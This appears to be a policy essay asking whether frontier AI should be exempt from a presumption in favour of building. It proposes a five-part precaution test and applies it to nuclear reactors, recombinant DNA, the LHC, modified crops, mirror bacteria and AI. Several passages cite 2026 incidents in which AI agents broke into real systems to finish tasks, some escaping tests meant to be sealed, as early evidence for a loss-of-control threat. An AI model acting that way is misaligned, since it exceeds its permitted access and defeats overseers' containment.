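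Matthew Barnett's challenge is harder to meet. He says he can't identify any historical precedent in which a general principle of caution before momentous changes was clearly vindicated. He sees no reason to think humanity would have been better off in the long run if Britain had industrialised much more slowly, under extensive controls. He adds that caution across a whole society is not a neutral default, because governments have to coerce people to achieve it.

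Governments were too slow to restrict asbestos because they ignored evidence of a specific harm, not because they lacked a general principle of caution, so the example doesn't answer Barnett. Thalidomide is a better example. American regulators kept this sedative off the market in the early 1960s because its maker had not shown that it was safe, while in other countries thousands of women who took it had children with damaged limbs. That case vindicated a general rule that drug makers must prove safety. But Barnett could reply that testing one pill is very different from slowing an industrial revolution, and that the same rule has kept good medicines from patients.

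Thalidomide is a convincing example in favour of caution because some countries allowed the drug and others didn't, so people could compare the outcomes. If caution had prevented a global catastrophe, nobody would have seen the catastrophe, and the caution might look wasteful. The lack of a clear precedent is therefore weaker evidence against caution than it seems, but it also means that supporters of the exemption have no record of success to cite. Barnett has a good answer to the claim that large consequences alone are a reason to slow down, so the case for exempting AI needs a more specific argument.

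### How a narrow exception could widen

Someone who wants to block a project for ordinary reasons can describe it as a danger to everyone. Sunstein's example is European farmers, who invoked precaution to hold back American competitors, who were more likely to use genetically modified crops. American environmental review is a more worrying precedent, because it grew partly out of concern about permanent losses, and opponents of wind and solar farms have since used it against them.

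Vague wording makes it easier for a precautionary argument to prove too much. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, examined the Wingspread Statement of 1998, which calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm". They found that the statement leaves open who must act, what counts as a threat and how much precaution is too much. They tried to make the wording more precise and concluded that each clarification made the principle less plausible.

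Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, would rely mainly on existing laws, modified as needed. He thinks that people who want comprehensive new rules wrongly treat AI as one technology, when it is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence. He is right that a rule about "AI" would invite the stretching that critics fear. But prosecutors and courts mostly act after harm has occurred, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

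Political pressure also works in the other direction. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes much of the opposition to precaution to vested interests that fear short-term costs. AI companies have a lot of money at stake, which gives them a reason to argue that their models fall outside any exception. It is therefore uncertain which way officials would err, but a poorly defined exception would still be unsafe.

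### From bare possibility to a credible mechanism

The philosopher Neil Manson divided each version of the precautionary principle into three parts. As Turner and Hartzell explain, a damage condition specifies the harm, a knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about its causes, and a remedy specifies what they should do. Manson's "catastrophe principle" combines a catastrophic harm with the weakest possible knowledge condition, which requires only that the harm be possible for all anyone knows.

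Manson compared this principle to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. The usual reply is that a different god might punish people who believe only to protect themselves. If mere possibility is enough, that god counts too, and the wager gives no reason to believe. Likewise, building AI and failing to build it might each conceivably destroy humanity, so mere possibility gives no reason to choose one over the other.

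His objection defeats any argument that relies on possibility alone, including the one about the gene-edited crop, but it doesn't show how much evidence would be enough. One common answer is to require a specific causal mechanism. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, quotes a version of the principle that applies only if "a scientifically plausible mechanism exists" by which an activity can lead to catastrophe. The philosopher David Resnik similarly requires scientific arguments for a threat, such as a close precedent or coherence with what people already know. In his view, a threat can be plausible even if it is very unlikely.

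Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, adds the condition that a threat must meet a minimum standard of evidence before its size counts. Many defenders of precaution think that a larger catastrophe requires less evidence. Without a minimum, this would justify action against any imagined catastrophe that was bad enough. The claim that 5G phone networks will ruin people's health fails Hopster's standard, so it doesn't matter how many people use phones.

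Setting the minimum is difficult. Turner and Hartzell point out that a very strict requirement would make the principle useless in the uncertain cases it was designed for. It is also unclear how to judge evidence that is itself doubtful. In Hopster's example, a climate model gives an 18 percent chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet will begin to collapse by 2050, but the model could be wrong. Officials then have to combine the 18 percent with their doubts about the model. Hopster thinks they can do this for climate change. It would be harder for frontier AI, because the available probabilities come mostly from personal judgement.

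Requiring a mechanism is compatible with the claim that AI's risks are poorly understood, because people can know how a disaster might begin without knowing how likely it is or where it would stop. The incidents of 2026 showed that some agents will break into real systems to complete a task, but nobody knows how far a much stronger agent would go. The requirement excludes catastrophes that nobody has imagined, which Carpenter and colleagues consider an important part of the danger. Anyone who adopts it therefore gives up some protection in return for a limit on what precaution can forbid.

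### Gardiner's conditions

Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, asked when it makes sense to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Used everywhere, this rule is far too cautious. It prefers an option that pays 7 or 6 to one that pays 15 or 5, and so gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner limited it with four conditions drawn from the work of John Rawls, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists:

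- Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they would reject have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic, so only credible threats count.

His everyday example is buying insurance. Even if homeowners don't know how likely a fire is, they can afford the premium but not the loss of the house.

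Frontier AI fits three of the conditions fairly well, if the mechanism is credible. The requirement that people care little about further gains is harder to meet. Someone in a rich country might not mind missing another doubling of income, but a patient with an incurable disease could care a great deal about what AI might do for medicine. Gardiner's rule therefore works best for precautions that leave medical progress mostly intact, and poorly for a long halt.

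Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. In his restatement, the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe and requires only a minimal sacrifice. Nearly every decision rule would recommend such a precaution, so the conditions give little help when the sacrifice is large. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his rule fits most people's intuitions about precaution, and offers practices from navigation as a better match. Still, Gardiner's conditions correctly identify what makes the AI case hard, which is that many people want the gains very much.

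### Steel's consistency and proportionality

Steel thinks a minimum standard of evidence can't prevent paralysis by itself. Suppose the principle applies whenever there is some scientific evidence of a catastrophe. If there is also some scientific evidence that the precaution would lead to one, the principle recommends both taking and avoiding the precaution.

Steel requires precautions to be proportional to the threat, which he defines as being consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the precautionary principle that justifies it doesn't also count against it. The efficient choice is the least costly of the consistent precautions. Steel uses the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example. If every version of the principle that supports a pre-emptive war also counts against it, the war can't be justified as a precaution. An attack on a rival country's data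 centres could also be inconsistent, since it might start the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent.

To choose a version of the principle, Steel sets a safety target and counts any failure to meet it as the relevant harm. He then picks the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice. For frontier AI, the result depends heavily on the target. The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols, whom Hopster quotes, defines catastrophes as "outcomes in which millions of people could suffer severely". By that definition, a pause could also be catastrophic, because tens of millions of people might die each year of diseases that AI would have cured. A principle aimed at such harms might recommend against both the pause and the technology.

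If the target is to avoid extinction, the deaths Barnett cares about no longer count against a pause. The pause would fail only if there were similarly good evidence that pausing could lead to extinction. Barnett could fairly object to a target that excludes those deaths. Consistency can't settle the dispute, because it applies only after someone has decided which harms matter.

### A five-part test

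These proposals, together with the economics of waiting, suggest a test. A government should restrict a new technology on the ground of irreversible catastrophe only if it meets all five conditions:

1. There is a credible mechanism, meaning a specific chain of causes from the activity to the disaster, with evidence for at least some of the links.
2. Nobody can set a credible bound on the loss that falls short of a disaster for everyone.
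3. There is no way back, because nobody could later undo the harm at an acceptable cost.
4. Restraint would bring information that could change the decision.
5. The precaution does not carry a comparable catastrophe of its own.

There is no credible mechanism by which 5G would cause the harms people feared. A highway can permanently destroy a neighbourhood, but the damage is limited. A fault in a hosted chatbot may reach users in every country, but the developer can withdraw the model. The information condition rules out delays from which nobody would learn anything. The safety of the precaution also needs checking, because precautions can themselves cause deaths. According to Hansen and Tickner, the American government's actions against swine flu in 1976 led to some deaths.

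Three of the five conditions, the mechanism, the bound and the way back, concern the technology. If it fails any of them, the build-first presumption stays in place. The other two concern the proposed rule, so the same technology can qualify for an exemption under one rule but not another. For example, a two-year pause in training might meet these two conditions even if a permanent ban or a war would not.

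Both sides should have to supply evidence. People who want a restriction should explain how the harm would happen, because nobody can disprove every possible scenario. Developers should show a limit on how bad the harm could be, since they know most about what they are building. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar proposal by Alessandra Arcuri, in which opponents of an activity provide some evidence of serious or irreversible harm and its proponents provide information about the activity.

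The information condition is the easiest to dispute. If frontier AI were almost certain to kill everyone, it would be absurd to build it merely because a pause would teach people nothing. Someone who thinks catastrophe is that likely has to compare the expected losses directly instead of using the test.

"Comparable" also needs care, because comparing worst cases and comparing average losses can lead to different conclusions. Even if AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths a year, a pause would have to last nearly 140 years to lose as many people as live today, so the worst case of a short pause is nowhere near comparable to extinction. But removing a 1 percent risk of extinction saves 82 million lives on average, which is fewer than a pause of a year and a half might lose. Passing the test therefore shows only that the danger deserves a proper comparison of losses, which officials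 still have to make to decide whether a precaution is worthwhile.

### What the test answers and what it leaves standing

The test answers the logical version of the objection, because the argument no longer applies to everything someone can imagine going wrong. An opponent of the gene-edited crop would have to explain how it could ruin the food supply everywhere and why farmers couldn't go back to the old seed. Checking whether the precaution itself risks a comparable catastrophe also deals with the paralysis Sunstein describes. What counts as credible remains somewhat vague, but Hopster is right that a vague boundary can still have clear cases on either side. The answer would fail if too many ordinary technologies passed the test, or if frontier AI didn't.

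The test answers the historical version of the objection only in part. Someone can accept that most past alarms were false and still deny that they are strong evidence about AI, if most of them would have failed the test. Saccharin, for instance, was suspected of harming the people who consumed it, and a government could take it off the shelves. But this reply leaves very few relevant cases, so supporters of the exemption can't show that alarms which pass the test are usually right. Barnett's request for a clear precedent also remains unmet for precaution on this scale.

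The conditions barely answer the political version of the objection. Officials, judges and campaigners would apply the test, and each condition contains a word they could stretch. An opponent of a power station could hire an expert to call a far-fetched mechanism credible, while an AI company could hire one to produce a reassuring bound. Requiring all five conditions makes abuse harder, because an opponent has to stretch several words at once. The larger danger is how a legislature might write the test into law. If anyone could sue over an agency's application of the five conditions, as opponents of building projects have sued over environmental reports, even a narrow exception would create a new way to block projects.

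## The limiting conditions tested on past and present technologies

Under the five-part test, a government should restrict a technology as a possible irreversible catastrophe only if there is a credible mechanism for the disaster, nobody can show that the loss would stop short of everyone, and nobody could undo the harm. Restricting the technology must also produce useful information and not carry a comparable risk of catastrophe. The table applies these conditions to five technologies that people have feared, and then to frontier AI. "Yes" means the case meets the condition, and a precaution passes only if every column is a yes.

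| Technology and precaution | Credible mechanism | No bound on the loss | No way back | Restraint brings information | Precaution is safe | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors: stop building them | Yes | No | Partly | Little | No, if coal replaces them | No |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974: defer some experiments | Yes, on the evidence then | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the late 1970s |
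| Large Hadron Collider: don't switch it on | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Modified crops: severe limits | No | Disputed | Partly | Some | Yes | No |
| Mirror bacteria: don't create them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier AI: pause training of stronger models | Partly | Yes, so far | Disputed | Disputed | Depends on the pause | Undecided |

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the hardest case, because many people feared it would cause a catastrophe and critics of vetocracy now consider its regulation a great mistake. The Washington Examiner's *Leave your AI panic next to yesterday’s nuclear power opposition* argues that America gave up its lead in nuclear energy to China, and asks whether the same will happen with AI. If reactors met the limiting conditions, anyone who used those conditions to justify restricting AI would have to defend restricting reactors too.

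The fear had an official source in WASH-740, a 1957 study by the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated reactors. The study estimated that a very severe accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission put the yearly chance of such an accident at around one in a million for each reactor, but conceded that nobody could ever know it exactly. A 1965 update raised the worst case to 45,000 deaths, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. According to Time magazine, the 1957 figures had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any critic's argument.

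Rules for nuclear plants multiplied in the 1970s. After a 1971 court decision about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, every new plant needed an environmental review. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). Regulators often applied new rules to half-built plants, so crews had to tear out and redo finished work. Regulators tightened the rules further after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979.

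Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, reports that the cost of building American nuclear plants, adjusted for inflation and excluding interest, rose from about $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants finished after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The typical plant under construction in 1979 cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones. In South Korea, which built one standard design repeatedly, the cost fell by about 40 percent between the first reactor and the most recent. Pielke concludes that America's rising costs were a policy choice.

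That conclusion is only partly secure. His historical figures come from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016; this is Ted Nordhaus, not the economist who answered Weitzman). In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected that the data were selective and that the figures leave out interest, which grows when a project runs late. The Korean figures come from the industry and were not independently audited.

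*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that American costs rose even when companies repeated a standard design. It attributed about 30 percent of the rise in the containment building's cost directly to on-site safety procedures. The costs studied were only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total, but the Institute for Progress applies the 30 percent figure to whole plants. The Institute also cites a 1980 study that attributed a 176 percent rise in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to regulation. Regulation was clearly a major cause, but poor management and low productivity also contributed.

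Some of the rules were also necessary. The Institute for Progress notes that nuclear plant designers had not considered earthquakes until a company proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault, and that experts had thought a meltdown astonishingly unlikely.

Nuclear power's safety record is nevertheless very good. Our World in Data counts about 4,000 deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and 574 from Fukushima. Nearly all the Fukushima deaths came from the stress of evacuation. It estimates that nuclear power causes 99.7 percent fewer deaths than coal for the same amount of electricity. Estimates for Chernobyl vary widely, but even if nuclear power's death rate were ten times higher, it would be only 3 percent of coal's.

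Reactors can credibly cause a disaster, since several have melted down, but they fail the test because the possible loss is bounded. A reactor can release only the radioactive material it holds, so engineers can estimate the worst case before anyone builds it. The 1965 figure of 45,000 deaths is about one in 180,000 of the people alive today. An accident on that scale would justify strict licensing, but it would not be a disaster for everyone. Stopping construction also fails as a precaution wherever coal replaces nuclear power, because the coal kills more people than reactor accidents would.

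The material inside a reactor limits the harm it can do, whereas no physical stock inside a frontier AI model limits what the model could do through other computers. Estimates of the reactor limit can be badly wrong, since the official worst case rose thirteenfold in eight years. But the higher figure would have to be too low by a further factor of 180,000 to change the verdict.

Nuclear weapons complicate the comparison more. The equipment that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and nobody can bound the harm from a nuclear war as they can for a reactor accident. This is a reason for international control of enrichment, not for more paperwork on power station construction. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) call for extreme caution where harm could spread worldwide, but they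 exempt small amounts of nuclear power because its harm is local and well studied. They are more worried about nuclear power in large quantities.

Supporters of the exemption can therefore call the regulation of reactors excessive and still want precaution for AI. They can't claim that a narrow test would have prevented the excess, because regulators made reactors expensive without arguing that a reactor could end the world. For about 50 years, American rules have required operators to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". Because the rules rest on the view that even the smallest dose adds some risk of cancer, an inspector can nearly always ask for further reductions.

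In July the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026), which now regulates reactors, proposed to replace the rule while keeping its dose limits. According to the American Institute of Physics, the proposal keeps the assumption that no dose is completely safe. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) opposes the change, while the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* argues that people have greatly overstated the danger of low doses. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists February 2027 as the date for the final rule.

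In October the NRC also finalised a rule to speed up contested licensing hearings, which often took years. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that most should now take about a year. These reforms came nearly half a century after Three Mile Island, which supports the fear that rules for AI could last far longer than the reasons for them.

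### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment, and in July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer the most worrying recombinant DNA experiments.

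The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace it with rules graded by risk. Researchers could do low-risk work in ordinary laboratories. Riskier work required sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and a few experiments stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, adopted detailed guidelines in 1976. It began relaxing them within three years and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

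The pause passes the test on the evidence available in 1974. Scientists could describe how the harm might happen and had evidence for parts of the chain: the virus caused tumours in animals, and *E. coli* lives in people. Nobody could say how far such a bacterium might spread or how to recall it. Waiting a few months risked no catastrophe and gave researchers time to work out how to study the danger safely. In one later experiment, under the strictest containment, researchers gave mice bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse tumour virus and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. This weakened the case for a credible mechanism, and therefore the reason for special treatment.

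The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments is the best precedent for treating the presumption in favour of building as conditional, because the precaution lapsed as the evidence improved. It doesn't show that precaution prevented a disaster, since the feared bacteria were probably never very dangerous. James Watson, who signed the letter calling for the pause, came to regret it. The pause was also unusually easy to organise, because the scientists were a fairly small group, many of them dependent on public grants, and could agree to wait without abandoning a large business.

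### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, smashes protons together at close to the speed of light. Before it started, some people feared that it would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others feared a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. People had raised similar fears in 1999 about the RHIC, an earlier collider on Long Island. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) examines how courts should handle requests to stop such machines.

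Physicists replied that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions with the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. The *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* cited the Moon's survival as evidence of safety. The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) added that some cosmic rays collide at higher energies than the LHC can reach, and that theory predicts any tiny black hole would vanish almost at once.

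A disaster at the Large Hadron Collider would have been total and permanent, so the case for alarm depends entirely on whether the collider could plausibly have caused one. The case fails on that question, because nobody had evidence that a collider could make a dangerous object, and the survival of the stars was evidence that it couldn't. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist at CERN, which runs the collider, spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰.

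Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. It is the chance of disaster if the physicists' argument is sound, and the argument might contain a mistake. Writing *X* for the disaster and *A* for a sound argument, the full probability is

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* given *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* given not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

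Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Such mistakes happen even in physics. In 1954 American weapons scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to release 4 to 8 megatons. It released 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The safety case for the RHIC also wrongly used the Earth's survival as evidence that collisions are safe, even though people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The RHIC had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this. Their estimate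 of the risk was still reassuring, at less than one in a trillion a year.

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC, supposing that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance of disaster given a flawed safety argument would have to be below 0.15 percent, even if the chance of a flaw were only one in 10,000. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low and called for more analysis. They also praised the LHC's safety case for its three layers of argument, all of which would have to fail before the danger became real. Physicists argued first that black holes would evaporate. If that was wrong, stable black holes should keep an electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped the ones that cosmic rays make. If that was wrong too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers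 can still see.

The collider therefore fails the test, but only because several independent arguments ruled out links in the chain of causes. The same standard should apply to an AI company that claims its model is safe. If there is a 1 percent chance that the company's argument is flawed, and a 1 percent chance of extinction if it is, the risk is at least one in 10,000, whatever figure the company gives. The formula also lowers confident predictions of extinction. If an argument makes extinction 99 percent likely, but has a 20 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk would otherwise be 5 percent, the overall risk is about 80 percent.

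Ord and colleagues don't think their reasoning forbids everything. Like Manson, they point out that without a plausible mechanism for catastrophe, acting and not acting are equally dangerous, so holding on to a pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world as dropping it.

### Genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues think genetically modified crops need strict precaution but small-scale nuclear power doesn't. Altered genes can spread into wild plants, and nobody can then remove them. A large share of the population also eats the crops. They regard ruin on that scale as infinitely bad, so no benefit could outweigh even a tiny chance of it. They would therefore require developers to show with near certainty that a crop is safe.

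Their case has the same weakness as other arguments from infinite loss, which is that any possible route to ruin would outweigh everything else. They add that someone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin is eventually certain to be ruined. That is true if the risk stays constant, but not if it falls fast enough. A risk that starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves each time never adds up to more than 1 in 5,000.

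Their test for a global danger is also too broad. They apply precaution to modified crops partly because so many people eat them, but the same reason would cover a new vaccine that billions of people may take. They write that analysts can tell whether a risk is systemic "without determining the specifics of such a risk", whereas the five-part test requires those specifics. Nobody has credibly explained how a modified crop could cause the world's food supply to collapse.

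The record since farmers adopted genetically modified crops in the 1990s is reassuring. By 2014, nearly 90 percent of American corn and 94 percent of soya was modified. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that food from these crops was worse for health than other food, although weeds that had evolved resistance to weedkillers had become a serious problem for farmers. As Taleb and colleagues would answer, a good record can't rule out a rare disaster, but it does make common or gradual harms less likely, and people had feared those too.

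They are also partly right about irreversibility. A grass genetically modified for golf courses escaped from test fields in Oregon in 2003, and people have not managed to eradicate it. But the grass is a local nuisance, and an altered gene can persist without doing much damage.

Uniform crops are a more credible danger, and they don't require genetic engineering. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15 percent of America's corn because most farmers were growing conventionally bred plants with the same weakness. Seed companies switched to other varieties, and the feared repeat in 1971 didn't happen. That experience supports varied seed and good seed banks over a ban on modification. Strict precaution can also block useful crops. In 2024 a Philippine court cited uncertainty about safety when it stopped the commercial growing of Golden Rice, which scientists had modified to supply vitamin A.

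The verdict might differ for a gene drive, because scientists design this kind of genetic change to spread through a whole wild population. Precaution for gene drives would not require precaution for ordinary modified corn.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but in the journal *Science* in December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror cells, warned against doing so. They thought making one would take at least a decade.

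They argue that a mirror bacterium might multiply inside people, animals and plants without provoking an effective defence, because immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules. Most viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it either. Experiments support part of this argument by showing that the body breaks down mirror proteins poorly and responds to them weakly. A mirror bacterium could presumably grow on some nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol, as ordinary bacteria can. This weakens the objection that it would starve because most food has the wrong handedness.

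A ban on creating mirror bacteria passes all five parts of the test. Nobody can say how far such an organism would spread, and it couldn't be collected again. Scientists can learn more about the danger by studying mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. A ban would also sacrifice little, because chemists can make mirror molecules for medicines without a living mirror cell. Scientists still disagree about how far research towards a mirror cell should go. At meetings in 2025, they discussed whether anyone should build a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. It would be useful for research but would also bring a mirror cell closer.

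The case of mirror bacteria shows that people who generally favour new technology can support restraint before any harm has occurred. But it is a much easier case than AI, because no industry or patients currently need mirror bacteria.

### Frontier AI

Whether frontier AI qualifies for the exemption depends on conditions that informed people dispute. The proposed mechanism for a permanent loss of control has partial support, because the break-ins of 2026 are evidence for its early steps, but the later steps are still a forecast.

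A critic could object that this treats crops more harshly than AI, since there is also evidence that modified genes escape. But people worried about AI can say what would come next and why greater ability would make it more likely, whereas Taleb and colleagues don't say how an escaped gene would ruin the food supply. The argument about AI therefore meets the condition as worded, which asks for evidence of only some of the links, though someone who wanted evidence for the decisive link would reject it.

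Unbounded harm is the best supported condition, because nobody has yet built enough of the defences that Kapoor and Narayanan hope will contain the harm. Whether the harm would be irreversible depends on whether a permanent loss of control could happen, which people dispute.

The sharpest dispute is over Barnett's claim that a pause would teach very little. The history of recombinant DNA supports a pause only if researchers can study the danger at a safe scale. Biologists could do this by testing a suspect bacterium in a sealed room. AI developers can study weaker models, but those may not behave like stronger ones. Several of the 2026 break-ins also began in tests that were supposed to be sealed off.

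How safe the precaution is depends on its form. A short pause that rivals also observed would be much less dangerous than a long pause or one that only a single country adopted.

The earlier cases were easier to settle for reasons that don't apply to AI. Engineers could measure the radioactive material in a reactor. Physicists could look at stars that had survived more violent collisions than those in their experiments, but there is no natural precedent for machines more capable than people. Researchers can give up mirror bacteria without losing much, whereas AI's possible benefits are very large. A government that waits for evidence as clear as it had in those cases may never get it, but this is not a reason to assume that AI passes.

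### Fitting the test to the cases

These results support the test less strongly than the table suggests, because whoever chose the conditions already knew how most of the cases had turned out. Five yes-or-no conditions can distinguish 32 kinds of case, so it is easy to find wording that sorts five historical examples in the desired way. The verdict also depends on how someone describes the activity. For example, reactors fail the test but uranium enrichment might pass, and gene drives come closer to passing than ordinary crops, which fail.

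One check is to apply the conditions using only what people knew at the time. Reactors would still have failed to meet them in 1957, because the worst case in WASH-740 fell far short of a global disaster. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA would still have met them. The RHIC case would have been undecided in 1999 until physicists had worked through the strangelet argument, and that uncertainty would have justified a delay of some months. Modified crops in the 1990s would still have lacked a chain of causes leading to catastrophe, though without a long record officials would have had less reason to be confident.

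Supporters and critics could check the conditions better by first agreeing on the wording, then applying it to technologies whose outcomes are still unknown. They could ask people with no stake in AI to judge whether each condition is met. If those judges disagreed widely about what counts as a credible mechanism, the test would be too vague to put into law.

It is hard to know whether precautions were worth taking, because an averted disaster leaves little evidence. Recombinant DNA could have a safe record because the early rules worked or because the danger never existed. The mouse experiments help to distinguish these explanations, but only because researchers could create a small version of the danger and study it. If scientists keep their promise not to make mirror bacteria, we may never find out whether the warning about them was right.

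## What the exception would cover and which rules it supports

If the disputed conditions hold, meaning that a permanent loss of control is a credible danger and restraint would teach people something useful, frontier AI would lose the presumption in favour of building. That would still leave open which activities the exception covers and what a government should do about them.

### Data centres and the strongest models

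The harm from a data centre, like that from a factory, is limited, and neighbours can foresee it. The harm from most AI products is also limited, since a regulator can withdraw a faulty one, such as a program for reading X-rays. The presumption in favour of building can therefore still cover both, along with the power lines they need. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has taken a similarly split view. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted the Food and Drug Administration to speed up its approval of drugs discovered by AI.

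The exception covers training the most capable models, using them inside the company and releasing them. It includes internal use because several of the 2026 break-ins happened during testing, and because a company would use a self-improving model for its own research before releasing it.

Local politics tends to mix these questions up. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them (*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, Political Wire, 2026). Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution (*Revolting Against Data Centers*, Capital B, 2026). These are objections to a building, and the argument for exempting frontier AI doesn't strengthen them. But Amodei had written in June that opposition to data centres was "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI". If he is right, some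 people voted on a building to express a view about the technology. A local ballot is a poor way to do that, because a company can train its models in another county, and the town may have turned away computing power that would have served hospitals.

On September 29, President Trump signed a safety accord with the heads of the leading AI companies and also backed a rapid expansion of data centres, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Someone can consistently support both, but each needs its own argument, because an auditor's approval of a model doesn't address residents' objections to the noise from a cooling plant.

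A government can restrict how companies use their chips without restricting how many they have, although fewer data centres would eventually mean less computing power for training. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that devotes 64 percent of its computing power to making models more capable and 19 percent to serving customers. Under their plan, the share for making models more capable might fall to 19 percent and the share for serving customers might rise to 51 percent, and every data centre would stay in use.

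The most capable models are hard to define. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. Winter and Bullock (2026) use this example in *Radical Optionality* to argue that an agency should write the definition and update it. That would keep the rule current, but an agency that can redefine "frontier" can also extend the term to small models. A legislature could reduce that danger by fixing the principle that the rule applies only to models near the top of some measure of capability, and leaving only the measurement to the agency.

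### Disclosure and testing

The table ranks five kinds of rule by how much society gives up.

| Rule | What society gives up | What has to be true | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Very little | The risks are poorly understood | Yes, except for secrets already published |
| Testing before release | Some weeks for each model | Tests can find a danger that would be hard to reverse after release | Yes |
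| Limit on pace | Some benefits come later | Slower progress makes a catastrophe less likely | Yes, by raising the limit |
| Temporary pause | All further progress, for a time | People can learn enough from existing models, and rivals don't overtake | Partly, since restarting may be risky |
| Permanent ban | Everything stronger models could offer | The danger outweighs all the benefits, whatever people learn later | Only by repeal, which a ban is meant to make unlikely |

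The best supported part of the exemption argument is enough to justify requiring disclosure. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid strict rules for now and meanwhile collect information, hire experts and improve their ability to test models, so that they can regulate competently if they have to. An abandoned Biden administration proposal suggests how light a reporting duty can be. In Winter and Bullock's account, it would have required about five companies to each email the government once every few months.

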